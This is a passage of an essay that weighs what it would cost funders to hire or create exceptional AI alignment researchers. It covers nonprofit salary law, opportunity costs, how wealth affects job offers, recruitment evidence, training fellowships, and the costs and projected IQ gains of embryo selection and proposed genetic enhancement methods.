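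The size of this effect depends on how much the others demand. If they settle for $600,000, the famous researcher costs $9 million a year in total. The raises also make it easier to keep good staff and hire more. Coefficient Giving already encourages its grantees to ask for larger budgets so they can pay more. But a funder that wanted higher salaries for everyone could pay for them without hiring anybody at $5 million.

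Matching an offer could cost a large funder more than it would cost a single employer, because the funder supports many organisations that compete for the same staff. If a raise of $500,000 a year spread to 200 researchers across its grantees, it would cost $100 million a year.

Funders could limit the effect on existing staff by keeping a highly paid recruit off the ordinary payroll. Colbourn's idea of paying mathematicians about $5 million for a one-year fellowship would do this. A visiting fellow has a different job from the permanent staff and leaves after a year, so the fellow's pay sets a less clear precedent than a new colleague's would. A funder could also create a separate organisation for the recruit, though it would have to pay for a second set of managers and offices.

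### What nonprofits may pay

American law sets no fixed ceiling on nonprofit salaries, but a tax-exempt charity may pay only "reasonable" compensation, which means what similar organisations would pay for similar work in similar circumstances. The comparison can include for-profit companies, so a charity could use frontier companies' salaries to justify paying a researcher several million dollars. Justifying $100 million would be harder, because few people have had such offers, and the evidence for them is largely disputed press reports.

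The penalties fall mainly on people with substantial influence over the charity, such as its directors and chief executive. If one of them receives too much, she owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and another 200% if she doesn't correct it in time. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can owe tax as well. A salary is easier to defend if board members with no stake in the decision approve it, compare it with others and record their reasons. A researcher with no influence over the charity is less likely to face these penalties, but a charity that consistently overpays its staff could still lose its tax exemption.

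A charity must also pay a 21% federal tax on pay above $1 million a year. This tax used to apply mainly to a charity's five highest-paid employees, but Congress extended it to all employees from 2026. A $5 million salary costs the charity $5.84 million, and a $100 million salary costs about $121 million. The $7 billion programme would cost about $8.4 billion if charities ran it. Donors could avoid the tax by employing people through an ordinary company, but they would usually lose the tax deduction for charitable gifts.

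A nonprofit has no owners, so it can't award shares in itself, but it could promise a researcher cash bonuses for staying. If donors had given it Anthropic shares, it could tie her bonuses to Anthropic's share price, which would replace much of what an Anthropic employee gives up by leaving. But she would profit from the success of a company she might have to criticise. METR refuses donations from frontier companies' employees to avoid a similar conflict of interest.

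### What would an expensive researcher have to achieve?

A funder that can afford a researcher still has to consider what else the money could buy. METR's advertised salary range tops out at about $503,000, a rough estimate of what an experienced alignment researcher outside the companies costs per year. At that rate, $100 million would pay for about 199 researcher-years.

| Pay for one person for a year | Researchers at $503,000 for the same pay | The same, counting the 21% tax |
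|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 | 2 |
| $5 million | 10 | 12 |
| $25 million | 50 | 60 |
| $100 million | 199 | 240 |

If the funder could hire the people in the last column instead, the expensive researcher would have to do more good than all of them together. At $5 million, that seems possible for somebody who leads a team well or opens up a useful line of research. At $100 million, she would have to do as much good as 240 experienced researchers for as long as the funder paid her, and the funder would have to know this before hiring her.

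The comparison counts only pay, which understates the case for the expensive researcher. Each of the 240 would also need computing power, managers and an office. If that cost another $500,000 per person, the funder could afford only about 121 of them for the cost of the $100 million researcher, including her own support and the tax. But the table also leaves out any raises for her colleagues, which would weaken the case for her. With those included, the $5 million hire in the 40-person organisation has to outdo about 50 researchers.

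It also matters whether enough people are available at $503,000. METR's chief executive has said she can raise money more easily than she can find people. If a funder with $100 million could find only 40 more good researchers at that salary, it would spend about $20 million on them. The famous researcher would need to be worth more than those 40 plus whatever the remaining $80 million could do elsewhere. If the funder had no other good use for that $80 million, a very high offer could be sensible even for someone worth only 50 ordinary researchers.

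Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that people are scarce. But it also expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, so its money still has other uses. Coefficient thinks a grant today is worth more than the same amount in two years, because organisations need time to hire and grow. That is a reason to spend quickly, though not to spend it all on one salary.

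Funders are short of staff as well. Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on increasing its impact, and in late 2025 its technical safety team had only three people investigating grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few advisers can find and check projects for them. This shortage makes large offers to individual researchers tempting, since a funder can spend $100 million with one decision. But a funder that can choose that person well could instead give her the $100 million to run a research group, as Coefficient did on a larger scale with Irving, and she might well prefer that. She would still need a salary, but most of the money would pay for other researchers and their computers.

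Hiring a researcher from Anthropic has a further cost if she already donates to alignment nonprofits. Suppose a long-serving employee gives them $1 million of her shares each year, and Anthropic adds $3 million. If she could continue, her gifts would pay for about eight researchers at $503,000 each. A nonprofit that hired her away would lose those future gifts and have to pay her salary too. It wouldn't lose the shares she has already earned and pledged if Anthropic still adds to them after she leaves. For a newer employee, whose gifts Anthropic only doubles, the lost gifts would have paid for about four researchers. So a funder may do better to ask some Anthropic staff for donations and hire people who have less to give.

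## Would higher pay bring better researchers into alignment work?

Even if a funder can afford a high salary, a good researcher will accept it only if it meets her reservation pay, the least she would take for the job. If a nonprofit raises a salary from $500,000 to $2 million, the raise brings in only people whose reservation pay lies between those sums. People who would accept less than $500,000 would have come anyway.

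### Why wealth changes the answer

A person takes an alignment job when its pay, plus the value she places on the work, outweighs her best outside offer. The value of the pay depends on how rich she already is. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Let W be her current wealth, A the total pay in the alignment job, O the total pay in the outside job, and v the extra value she places on the alignment job for reasons other than pay. She accepts if

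ln(W + A) + v > ln(W + O).

Suppose Meta offers $100 million and a nonprofit offers $2 million, both over four years. A researcher who already has $0.5 million would end up with either $100.5 million or $2.5 million, a gap of ln(100.5/2.5), or 3.7 units. For one who has $20 million, the gap is ln(120/22), or 1.7 units. To turn Meta down, the first researcher would have to value alignment work as much as a 40-fold increase in her wealth, and the second as much as a 5.5-fold increase. A researcher with $200 million would have to value it only as much as an increase of about 49%.

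Wealth weakens the funder's offer in the same way. If the nonprofit raises its offer from $2 million to $10 million, the researcher with $0.5 million gains 1.4 units and the one with $20 million gains only 0.3. So both Meta and a foundation find it harder to attract rich researchers with money, and these researchers' choice depends mostly on v, which covers access to computing power, colleagues, hours, prestige and beliefs about which work does good. The value of v is negative for someone who would rather do capabilities research.

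Some people don't value money logarithmically. A researcher who plans to give her money away may value the hundredth million almost as much as the first, because it would do almost as much good. Others never feel rich enough. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) that clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Some researchers also expect AI systems to take over much of the work of improving AI, which would end the premium on their skills. A researcher who expects this is poorer than someone with the same savings and secure future earnings, so she has more reason to take the highest offer now.

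### Do researchers give up pay for work they value?

Economists have tested whether scientists accept lower pay for more scientific freedom by studying postdoctoral biologists who held several job offers at once. Among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed more science paid less, even when university jobs were excluded. Comparing different people can hide this trade-off, because the most able scientists tend to receive offers with both higher pay and more freedom.

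The result is encouraging for nonprofits, but it comes from ordinary job offers in biology, where researchers gave up far less than Meta's recruits would have had to. It is also an average, and a funder who wants 50 people needs only 50 good researchers to accept a pay cut, even if the average researcher wouldn't.

Workers in other fields also accept less pay in exchange for features such as remote work, according to experiments reviewed in *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026). But good conditions don't always come with low pay. In about ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025, jobs requiring AI skills were more likely than comparable jobs to mention remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture. Before generative AI spread, small and medium-sized firms more often offered benefits in place of high wages, while the largest listed companies tended to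 offer both. That difference has shrunk since 2022, as more firms of every size offer both. Few of these advertisements are for frontier research, but they suggest that a nonprofit can't count on pleasant conditions to offset a low salary. It needs to offer something that companies find hard to copy, such as independence.

One engineer who turned Meta down told The Verge that the company was offering $1 million to $1.4 million a year in total compensation for many AI jobs. He suspected that much of it depended on subjective performance reviews, and he had heard that staff worked around the clock. He didn't think the move was worthwhile for a few hundred thousand dollars more than he was earning. His refusal shows that working conditions can outweigh a moderate raise, but it is weak evidence about whether he would have refused $20 million.

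Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described stronger loyalty in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025). He said he had spoken to plenty of staff who rejected Meta's offers, including some who wouldn't talk to Zuckerberg at all, and he credited their belief in Anthropic's mission. They also held shares in a company whose value was rising quickly, so some may have stayed for the money. In the model, those shares count as part of Anthropic's offer, but nobody outside the company knows how much stock the people who refused held.

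Data on how long people stay have the same problem. In May 2025, before Meta's recruitment drive, SignalFire reported the share of recruits who were still at each company after two years:

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. But Anthropic's retention rate was only two points higher than that of DeepMind, which belongs to an advertising company. If mission explained most of the movement from OpenAI to Anthropic, we would expect a larger gap, although DeepMind's noncompete contracts may have kept some people from leaving. Retention also depends on how good people's other options are.

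A later change at DeepMind is more informative. Using Zeki Data's figures, Nolan reported that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The decline coincided with a shift towards products and tighter rules on publishing, including a six-month embargo on some papers. One former engineer said that older staff thought they had joined a research laboratory and were suddenly building products for Google. DeepMind had become a worse place to work for people who wanted open-ended science, but competitors were also offering cash and shares at the same time. Of those who left in the most recent twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, which offered its mission and fast-rising shares, and 21% went to Meta, which offered cash.

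Higher pay should matter least to researchers who are already very rich. Noam Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars when Google licensed Character.AI's technology, yet he left for OpenAI in 2026. Fortune (2026) judged money an unlikely reason for his move or for John Jumper's to Anthropic, but acknowledged that the two companies' stock market listings could make both men far richer. An industry source quoted by The Verge said that at least a few hundred top researchers and engineers are "post-money", meaning that they could retire and will work only for leaders and plans they believe in. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that the AI engineers she hires often care less about a raise than about not making the world worse. Those engineers were already willing to consider a nonprofit, so they aren't a random sample.

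### What happens when companies want someone more

The best evidence that job offers move researchers comes from *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026). It examines people who submitted papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the three leading AI conferences, where acceptance depends partly on luck. The conference publishes rejected papers and referees' scores as well as accepted papers, so an economist can compare people whose papers received similar scores.

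Referees score each paper from 1 to 10. The conference accepted more than 80% of papers with an average score above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5, but decisions between those scores were hard to predict. The analysis covers about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020. It gives more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones in their referees' scores, age, education, publications and earlier jobs. After this adjustment, accepted and rejected authors were equally likely to have worked for a top technology company in the three years before the conference, so acceptance probably caused any later difference between them.

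Acceptance raised the chance of moving to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM by 2.9 percentage points in the following year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, reaching 9.4 points after three years. It was about 2 points for people already employed by universities.

A nearly arbitrary decision about one paper shouldn't change a researcher's ability or her taste for company work; it mainly changes how much employers want her. So some researchers who would otherwise have stayed elsewhere joined companies once employers wanted them more. They did so even though people who join these companies publish far less afterwards. Five years after the move, they published 57% fewer papers a year than expected based on the study's comparison group of researchers who took tenure-track jobs. For the researchers who moved because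 of increased demand, whatever the companies offered outweighed the freedom to publish that the biologists had accepted lower pay for.

We don't know how much of what the companies offered was pay. The paper has data on jobs, not on offers or salaries, and a job at Google also brings computing power, colleagues and prestige. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and its sample of first-time submitters ends before the recent boom. The smaller effect on university staff doesn't prove that they are less interested in money. Employers already know a professor's record, so they learn little from another paper, whereas one good paper can establish a student's reputation.

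Employers that pay less than Google can win researchers whom Google might also want. Among female students and postdocs, acceptance had no lasting effect on moves to top companies, but it raised the chance of getting a tenure-track job in the next two years by about 7 percentage points. Among men, it increased moves to companies but not academic appointments. Universities may have been especially keen to hire women, or the women may have preferred academic jobs.

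Part of the study suggests that sponsoring a conference is a cheap way to recruit. Companies paid between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor the one studied, in return for a booth and a chance to meet authors. Among students and postdocs, having a paper accepted raised the chance of joining a smaller sponsor within a year by about one percentage point, with no such effect for companies that sponsored only in other years. The effect is small, but a nonprofit that hired one good researcher this way would have spent much less than if it had raised a salary to $2 million.

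### Does high pay attract the wrong people?

In 2025, Amodei said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to a mission, and he expected high pay to attract people who lacked it. A year later, an unnamed source told Axios that Amodei feared new recruits were coming to Anthropic for the money. The Next Web relayed the retort that Anthropic pays more than any other AI company.

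Anthropic tries to screen out candidates who come for the money. Every candidate has a culture interview, and according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one was asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Another candidate wrote anonymously that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer. Anthropic also doesn't negotiate pay. But a candidate who wants the money has an incentive to give the answer the interviewer wants, and *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that some candidates pay more than $4,000 for private coaching before their interviews.

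Amodei's worry matters more in alignment research than in most jobs because good work is hard to recognise. A manager can check whether a program runs even if the programmer came for the money. But an alignment researcher who wants to keep a $5 million salary might choose problems that look impressive and avoid saying that her method has failed, and a funder who can't tell this from good work has to trust her motives.

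But low pay also has a selection effect, because better researchers usually have better outside offers. If two people are equally committed to alignment, but one has an offer of $5 million a year and the other has one of $600,000, a nonprofit paying $400,000 is much more likely to get the second. It can get the first only if she is unusually committed or already rich.

A hypothetical nonprofit receives 100 suitable applications at its normal salary, 60 of them from people committed to the work. When it doubles the salary, it receives 300, 90 of them from committed people. The committed share falls from 60% to 30%, but the nonprofit has 30 more committed people to choose from. If interviews screen out four-fifths of the uncommitted applicants and none of the committed ones, committed people make up 88% of those who pass at the normal salary and 68% at the higher one. Whether the higher salary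 helps depends on how good the extra 30 committed applicants are and how much harm an uncommitted colleague does.

Field experiments have measured these effects in other kinds of work. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a Mexican government programme that hired community development agents for poor areas. The programme randomly assigned recruitment sites to advertise jobs at either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and better-paid previous jobs, who were at least as inclined towards public service as applicants at the lower salary. It also made the posts easier to fill. The estimated elasticity was about two, meaning that 10% more pay brought roughly 20% more people willing to do the job.

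An experiment in Uganda found the opposite effect on motivation. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports that an aid organisation recruiting village health promoters, a new job with uncertain earnings, varied how much it told people they could expect to earn. Higher expected earnings drew more applicants but put off the most public-spirited ones, who took them as a sign that the job did less for the community. Public-spirited recruits tended to stay longer and work better.

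The Ugandan result is probably most relevant to a new organisation that candidates know only from its job advertisement. If the organisation offered $5 million a year, candidates might assume it was another AI company presenting itself as a charity. METR has published enough work for candidates to judge it directly, so a raise there should affect their view of it less.

We can't infer much about nine-figure pay from either experiment. The Mexican salaries differed by a third, and $5 million is ten times what METR pays its best-paid researchers. The applicants in both countries were also poor by the standards of AI researchers, so a raise would have meant more to them. And the Mexican study measured motivation with questionnaires before people started work, which wouldn't identify somebody who later produced useless research. The experiments are most useful for judging a moderate raise. They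 show that higher pay can attract more capable applicants without attracting less motivated ones, but that it doesn't always do so.

### The case that money can't easily buy talent

A widely read essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that funders overestimate how easily they can get talented people by spending money. The essay dates from when effective altruists mostly discussed finance as the alternative career, but most of its reasoning applies to AI companies.

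One argument is that skill doesn't come in interchangeable units. Two researchers who are each half as good as a third can't do her work between them, partly because they spend time coordinating. In some markets, the person with a small advantage also gets the whole reward, as when two traders look for the same opportunity and the faster one always finds it first. The best people can therefore cost many times as much as people slightly below them, and there may be nobody available at the level a funder wants. The charity now called Coefficient Giving once gave 12 promising researchers trials of several months and hired only five, although it had billions of dollars to spend.

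The essay also argues that money has the least effect on the people funders most want. Many great scientists are obsessed with their subject, and no reasonable salary would persuade the mathematician Terence Tao to join a hedge fund. Hiring people who do respond to money is a problem too. If the head of an alignment organisation would leave for any job that paid more, even a harmful one, it would be hard to trust her judgement on research that outsiders can't check. The essay recommends that organisations get better at training and supervising people, so that they can use researchers who don't already share their aims.

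Someone from the research group Rethink Priorities replied that the group had used money to hire many researchers, some of whom would not otherwise have worked on such problems, and that a lack of funding was stopping it from hiring more. A critic answered that the group was hiring people whom others had drawn in, and doubted that it could hire many who hadn't already spent a long time around the movement. On that view, paying people who are willing to come is still useful, but it doesn't show that money can win over outsiders.

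Tao's example is also less decisive than it looks, because his preference for mathematics over finance might not keep him out of alignment research, which has difficult mathematical problems too. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman moved into AI safety without any reported nine-figure offer.

The LessWrong writer who estimated that funders might spend $7 billion a year on such hires had doubts more specific to the AI industry. Many researchers are loyal to their companies, and the best are already rich. Meta spent huge sums and, in the writer's view, did not get many of the top people. Researchers who have never worked on safety may enjoy capabilities research more, and might do alignment research badly because it requires somewhat different skills and they aren't interested enough in it.

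For a funder planning to pay tens of millions, the most serious of these doubts seems to be whether the researcher has the right skills. Ruoming Pang was reportedly worth more than $200 million to Meta because he could build and run large models. Some alignment work needs that skill, but other work needs someone who can design an experiment to find out whether a model is concealing something, and nobody knows whether Pang is better at this than a good METR researcher on $400,000. A short paid trial, which METR gives its own candidates, would let a funder find out before making a large offer. It would reveal less about whether the person can keep choosing good problems over several years.

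Loyalty is a weaker objection, because a foundation could overcome it more easily than Meta could. Meta asked people to leave one company for a competitor whose models had disappointed and whose purpose many of them didn't share. A foundation can ask them to work on a danger that some already take seriously, and let them publish what they find. The LessWrong writer accepts that safety is a much more compelling cause than working at Meta. But a researcher who cares about safety can often move to an alignment team in her own company and keep her shares, so a foundation also has to give her a reason to leave.

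Funders also have little evidence about pay between ordinary nonprofit salaries and Meta's offers. METR raised its advertised pay for researchers by about 80% in roughly two years and was hiring steadily by 2026, though public concern about AI also grew during that time. Hardly anyone has offered experienced alignment researchers $1 million to $3 million a year. A funder could test the effect of higher pay as the Mexican government did, by advertising similar jobs at different salaries, such as $500,000 and $1.5 million, and comparing the applicants. METR already gives candidates sample tasks, so it could check whether the higher salary attracted people who did better on them. If it did, the extra cost would be small compared with one nine-figure package.

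Hiring a capabilities researcher could also help by slowing the work she leaves behind. This benefit is real if she was hard to replace, but it is probably small for most hires. Hiring 20 people from Aaron Sines's estimated pool of 1,000 to 2,000 would remove 1% to 2% of it. Zeki found that DeepMind's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 27% a year and Anthropic's by 152%. At DeepMind's rate, the industry would replace that many people in about a month, though not necessarily their experience.

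### Who would come at what price?

The model gives a rough idea of who would respond to a raise. Suppose a researcher values doing alignment work as much as she would value doubling her total wealth, including the pay from her outside offer. Her reservation pay over the contract is then (O − W)/2, where O is the outside offer and W is her present wealth. If she prefers the company job equally strongly, she needs 2O + W. The table applies these formulas to three hypothetical people with four-year contracts.

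| Person | Wealth | Outside offer per year | Needed per year if she prefers alignment | If she has no preference | If she prefers the company job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New PhD | $0.1 million | $1 million | $0.49 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Mid-career researcher | $4 million | $5 million | $2 million | $5 million | $11 million |
| Already wealthy researcher | $30 million | $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | $17.5 million |

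The new PhD would accept a salary near the top of METR's advertised range, but not one near the bottom. So for people at the start of their careers, an extra $200,000 in salary can determine whether an employer gets somebody who likes the work. The conference study also suggests that students and postdocs are the easiest group to recruit. But they need supervision, and experienced alignment researchers have little time to give it. Higher starting salaries could therefore bring in more good people than the field can train.

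Money matters much more for the mid-career researcher. She would accept $500,000 a year only if she valued the work as much as quadrupling her wealth, but at $2 million she would need to value it only as much as doubling her wealth. If many capable people value the work somewhere between those amounts, nonprofits are losing researchers they could hire for far less than $100 million. These researchers would also have the experience to lead projects and train beginners, so salaries of this size are the most promising to test. Each hire could still cost much more than her own salary if colleagues' pay had to rise too.

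Pay has the least effect on the wealthy researcher's choice. She would do alignment work for nothing if she preferred it, and even $17 million a year wouldn't draw her away from capabilities research if she preferred that. A funder would do better to spend the money on computers and colleagues for her, or to let her run her own group, since researchers at this level say they care about computing power and control over what they work on. Argument may also change her preference, at no cost to the funder, if it convinces her that her company's models are dangerous.

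People also move from one row to the next. A mid-career researcher who stays until $20 million of shares have vested will have about $24 million, and if her next offer is again $5 million a year, her reservation pay for alignment work falls from $2 million a year to zero. Many Anthropic employees will be able to sell most of their shares from spring 2027. Some will want more money or prefer to stay with their colleagues, but others whom a foundation couldn't afford in 2026 may accept an ordinary salary a year later if the foundation has work they want to do.

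## What would it cost to create exceptional researchers instead of hiring them?

A funder who can't attract enough good researchers with pay could spend the money on producing more of them. The quickest way is to train people who are already able and interested. In fellowships such as MATS, participants do a research project under an experienced mentor.

If a fellowship spends $60,000 on each participant and half of them go on to alignment work, it spends $120,000 per alignment researcher. But if half of those researchers would have found such a job anyway, it spends $240,000 for each person it adds to the field. A second fellowship that also spends $60,000 per participant might send 80% of them into alignment. If three-quarters of that group would have gone anyway, it spends $300,000 per added person, despite its higher placement rate.

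Retraining established researchers costs more. Jacob Tsimerman's institute has $10 million and 30 places for visiting mathematicians, so it could spend up to about $330,000 on each if it filled every place and had no other expenses. Some will presumably return to their old subjects afterwards.

Training improves people's knowledge much more than their underlying ability. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen want people more capable than anyone alive, so they look to biology instead.

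### How embryo selection works

In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors collect a woman's eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. A couple often has several embryos to choose from, which differ genetically in the same way as brothers and sisters. Companies that sell embryo selection read the DNA of a few cells from each one and calculate its polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants:

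score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and b is a weight that researchers estimate by comparing the DNA and test results of a very large number of people. For example, if each copy of a variant is associated with 0.02 more IQ points, an embryo with two copies scores 0.04 for that variant. The parents then see the scores and choose an embryo.

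Companies that sell embryo selection, including Herasight, Nucleus Genomics and Orchid Health, charge up to $50,000, according to *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ* (Small, 2026). Live Science (2026) reports that Nucleus and Herasight both test for intelligence, and that one IVF cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars before any testing. Couples who need IVF to have children pay for the cycle anyway, but for other couples it is part of the cost of selection.

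### How many IQ points do parents get?

The companies now claim larger IQ gains. In 2024, Heliospect Genomics charged $50,000 to test 100 embryos and claimed a gain of six points, according to Basile's *Increase a baby’s IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?* (2024). In September 2026, Nucleus advertised 14 points, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). That is the expected difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. It exaggerates what parents gain, because without the test they would get a random embryo rather than the worst one. Nucleus's white paper estimates a gain over an average embryo of about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

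A simple formula reproduces these numbers:

expected gain = k × r × s.

The first term, k, is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations: 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The second term, r, is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings. Nucleus claims its score accounts for 19% of the variance in IQ between siblings, so r is √0.19, or 0.44. The last term, s, is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, about 10.6 points if half the variance in IQ lies within families. The expected gain from selecting the best of ten embryos is then 1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6, or about 7 points.

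The company's arithmetic is sound, so the gain depends on whether its score really explains 19% of the variance in IQ. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten, which corresponds to a score that explains only about 4%. Scores have improved since then because researchers have data on more people. Nucleus trained its score on about 500,000 people and tested it on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a British health database. But the company ran this evaluation itself, measured IQ with a verbal and numerical reasoning test, and adjusted the result upwards to allow for that test's unreliability.

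These measurements come from adults, so the gain for an embryo is a projection. Nucleus began scoring embryos only in 2025, and any child selected this way is still too young for a meaningful IQ test.

A week before Nucleus announced its new model, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately identify a couple's smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both the watchdog and the white paper could be right, because choosing by score can raise average IQ even if the score doesn't reliably predict any one embryo's IQ. With two embryos and a correlation of 0.44 between score and IQ, the higher-scoring embryo would have the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

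Parents would probably gain less than the formula suggests. Many embryos don't lead to a birth, and the parents then have to use the next one on their list. If each transfer had a 50% chance of success, the expected gain from five embryos would fall from 5.4 points to about 3. Most parents also care about other traits. Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases as well as height and body mass index, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Many parents want an embryo with a low overall risk of disease, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, and that embryo often won't have the highest intelligence score.

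Choosing from more embryos would help, but each additional embryo would add less. Using the same score, the best of 100 embryos would be about 12 points above average and the best of 1,000 about 15. Nobody can collect 1,000 eggs from one woman. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes in vitro gametogenesis, which would make eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, as a way around this limit.

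### What an extra exceptional child would cost

A small increase in average IQ can produce a much larger proportional increase in the number of people with very high IQs. Suppose 1,000 couples with an average IQ of 100 each pay $30,000 for IVF and $50,000 for testing, get ten embryos, and have a child who gains the 7 IQ points Nucleus projects. Selection would raise the number of children with an IQ above 145 from one or two to four or five. The programme would cost $80 million, or roughly $25 million for each extra child above 145.

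The result depends heavily on the parents. If their children would average an IQ of 130 without selection, about 8% would exceed 145, and selection would raise this to a little over 20%. Each extra child above 145 would then cost about $600,000. In both cases parents might pay most of the cost, since they want healthy and clever children for their own reasons. But an IQ of 145 isn't enough to make somebody an exceptional researcher, and most of these children would presumably go into other work.

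### Fifty IQ points for $100,000?

Benson-Tilsen thinks much larger gains are possible. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he imagines a genome whose polygenic score is 10 standard deviations above average, which he calls 10 SDs of raw selection power. Existing scores explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ, which he rounds down to a ninth. The correlation between score and IQ is therefore at least √(1/9), or a third, and the expected gain is

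10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 SDs, or 50 IQ points.

The gain changes with the quality of the score:

| Variance in IQ that the score explains | Correlation | Gain from 10 SDs of raw selection |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (implied by the 2019 estimate) | 0.20 | 2 SDs, or 30 points |
| 11% (Benson-Tilsen's assumption) | 0.33 | 3.3 SDs, or 50 points |
| 19% (Nucleus's claim for siblings) | 0.44 | 4.4 SDs, or 65 points |

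Even a gain of 50 points would fall well short of his target of seven SDs. If the parents were average, their children would have an average IQ of 150, and on a normal curve about 3.5 million living people score that high. The children would still vary, because the score leaves most of the variance unexplained, but only about one in 20,000 would reach seven SDs. At $100,000 per genome, each such person would cost about $2 billion, although a normal curve is a poor guide so far from the average. If the parents' children would otherwise average three SDs above the mean, selection would raise that average to about 6.3, and a sizeable minority might reach seven.

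The price of very roughly $100,000 is Benson-Tilsen's estimate for iterated meiotic selection, which nobody can do yet. Meiosis is the kind of cell division that makes eggs and sperm, and it shuffles a parent's two sets of chromosomes into one. Scientists would induce meiosis in a lab culture, pick the resulting cells with the highest scores, combine them and repeat. Each round would work like a generation of selective breeding, but several would take a few months instead of a century. Embryo selection gains so much less because parents choose only once, from a few embryos.

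Another proposal is chromosome selection, in which scientists would assemble a genome from the best individual chromosomes of several cells. If a sperm's 23 chromosomes contributed equally to the score, choosing the best of ten versions of each would raise it about 4.8 (√23) times as much as choosing the best of ten complete sets. This is because scientists wouldn't have to accept a poor chromosome 2 to get an excellent chromosome 1.

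### The missing step

To develop into a baby, a cell needs the right epigenetic marks as well as the right DNA. These marks are chemical changes that help determine which genes are active, and eggs and sperm acquire a special pattern of them as they mature. A cell from a laboratory culture has the wrong pattern, so an embryo made from it would probably not develop normally. Scientists don't fully understand which pattern is needed or how to restore it. Benson-Tilsen calls restoring it the main bottleneck.

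In *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics*, a list for scientists and funders, he describes several possible solutions. Scientists could edit the marks directly, or grow reproductive tissue in which cells mature into eggs or sperm as they do in the body. They could also remove the cells that make sperm, culture them and put them back. He would like someone to try extreme selection in farm animals first, and a primate research centre to test the reproductive methods.

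DNA damage is another obstacle. Cultured cells pick up at least one new single-letter mutation each time they divide, and probably three or more. A 20-year-old man's sperm might have a couple of dozen new mutations and a 70-year-old's well over a hundred, but cells that spend several months in culture could have hundreds. Some of these mutations would help the cells multiply, as cancer mutations do. Benson-Tilsen suggests that chromosome selection might avoid the problem by needing less time in culture, but he calls this very speculative.

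The $100,000 also leaves out the cost of developing the method. If development cost $1 billion, it would add $100,000 per child if spread over 10,000 children, or $10 million per child if spread over 100. Scientists would first have to make the method work, and then the children would have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen expects growing up to take 15 to 20 years, because von Neumann was doing important mathematics at about 20.

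### Editing adult brains

Gene editing in adults would avoid most of that wait, and adults could consent to it. Doctors would change the DNA in their brain cells to versions associated with higher IQ. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling is a gain of two to three SDs (30 to 45 points), well above anything embryo selection offers, though like his other figures this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

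He expects less from editing adults because many of the relevant genes act during childhood, and an adult brain is past the periods when it learns most easily. The practical obstacle is getting editing molecules into a large share of the brain's billions of cells, since many cells would receive none. The editors can also damage DNA, and a mistake in a living brain might be impossible to reverse. Until somebody solves these problems, nobody can put a meaningful price on the treatment.

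He is similarly doubtful about implants that would add connections between parts of the brain. Present devices have fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a large effect would take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

| Method | Price per person | Projected gain | Delay | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research fellowship | $240,000–$300,000 per added researcher in the examples above | Skills rather than ability | Months | In use |
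| Embryo selection | IVF at tens of thousands of dollars, plus up to $50,000 | 2.5–7 IQ points | 15–20 years or more | On sale; no results from selected children |
| Iterated meiotic selection | Very roughly $100,000, plus development | 30–65 points | Development, then 15–20 years | Does not exist |
| Adult gene editing | Unknown | At most 30–45 points | Development | No adequate delivery method |

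### Why geneticists and doctors object

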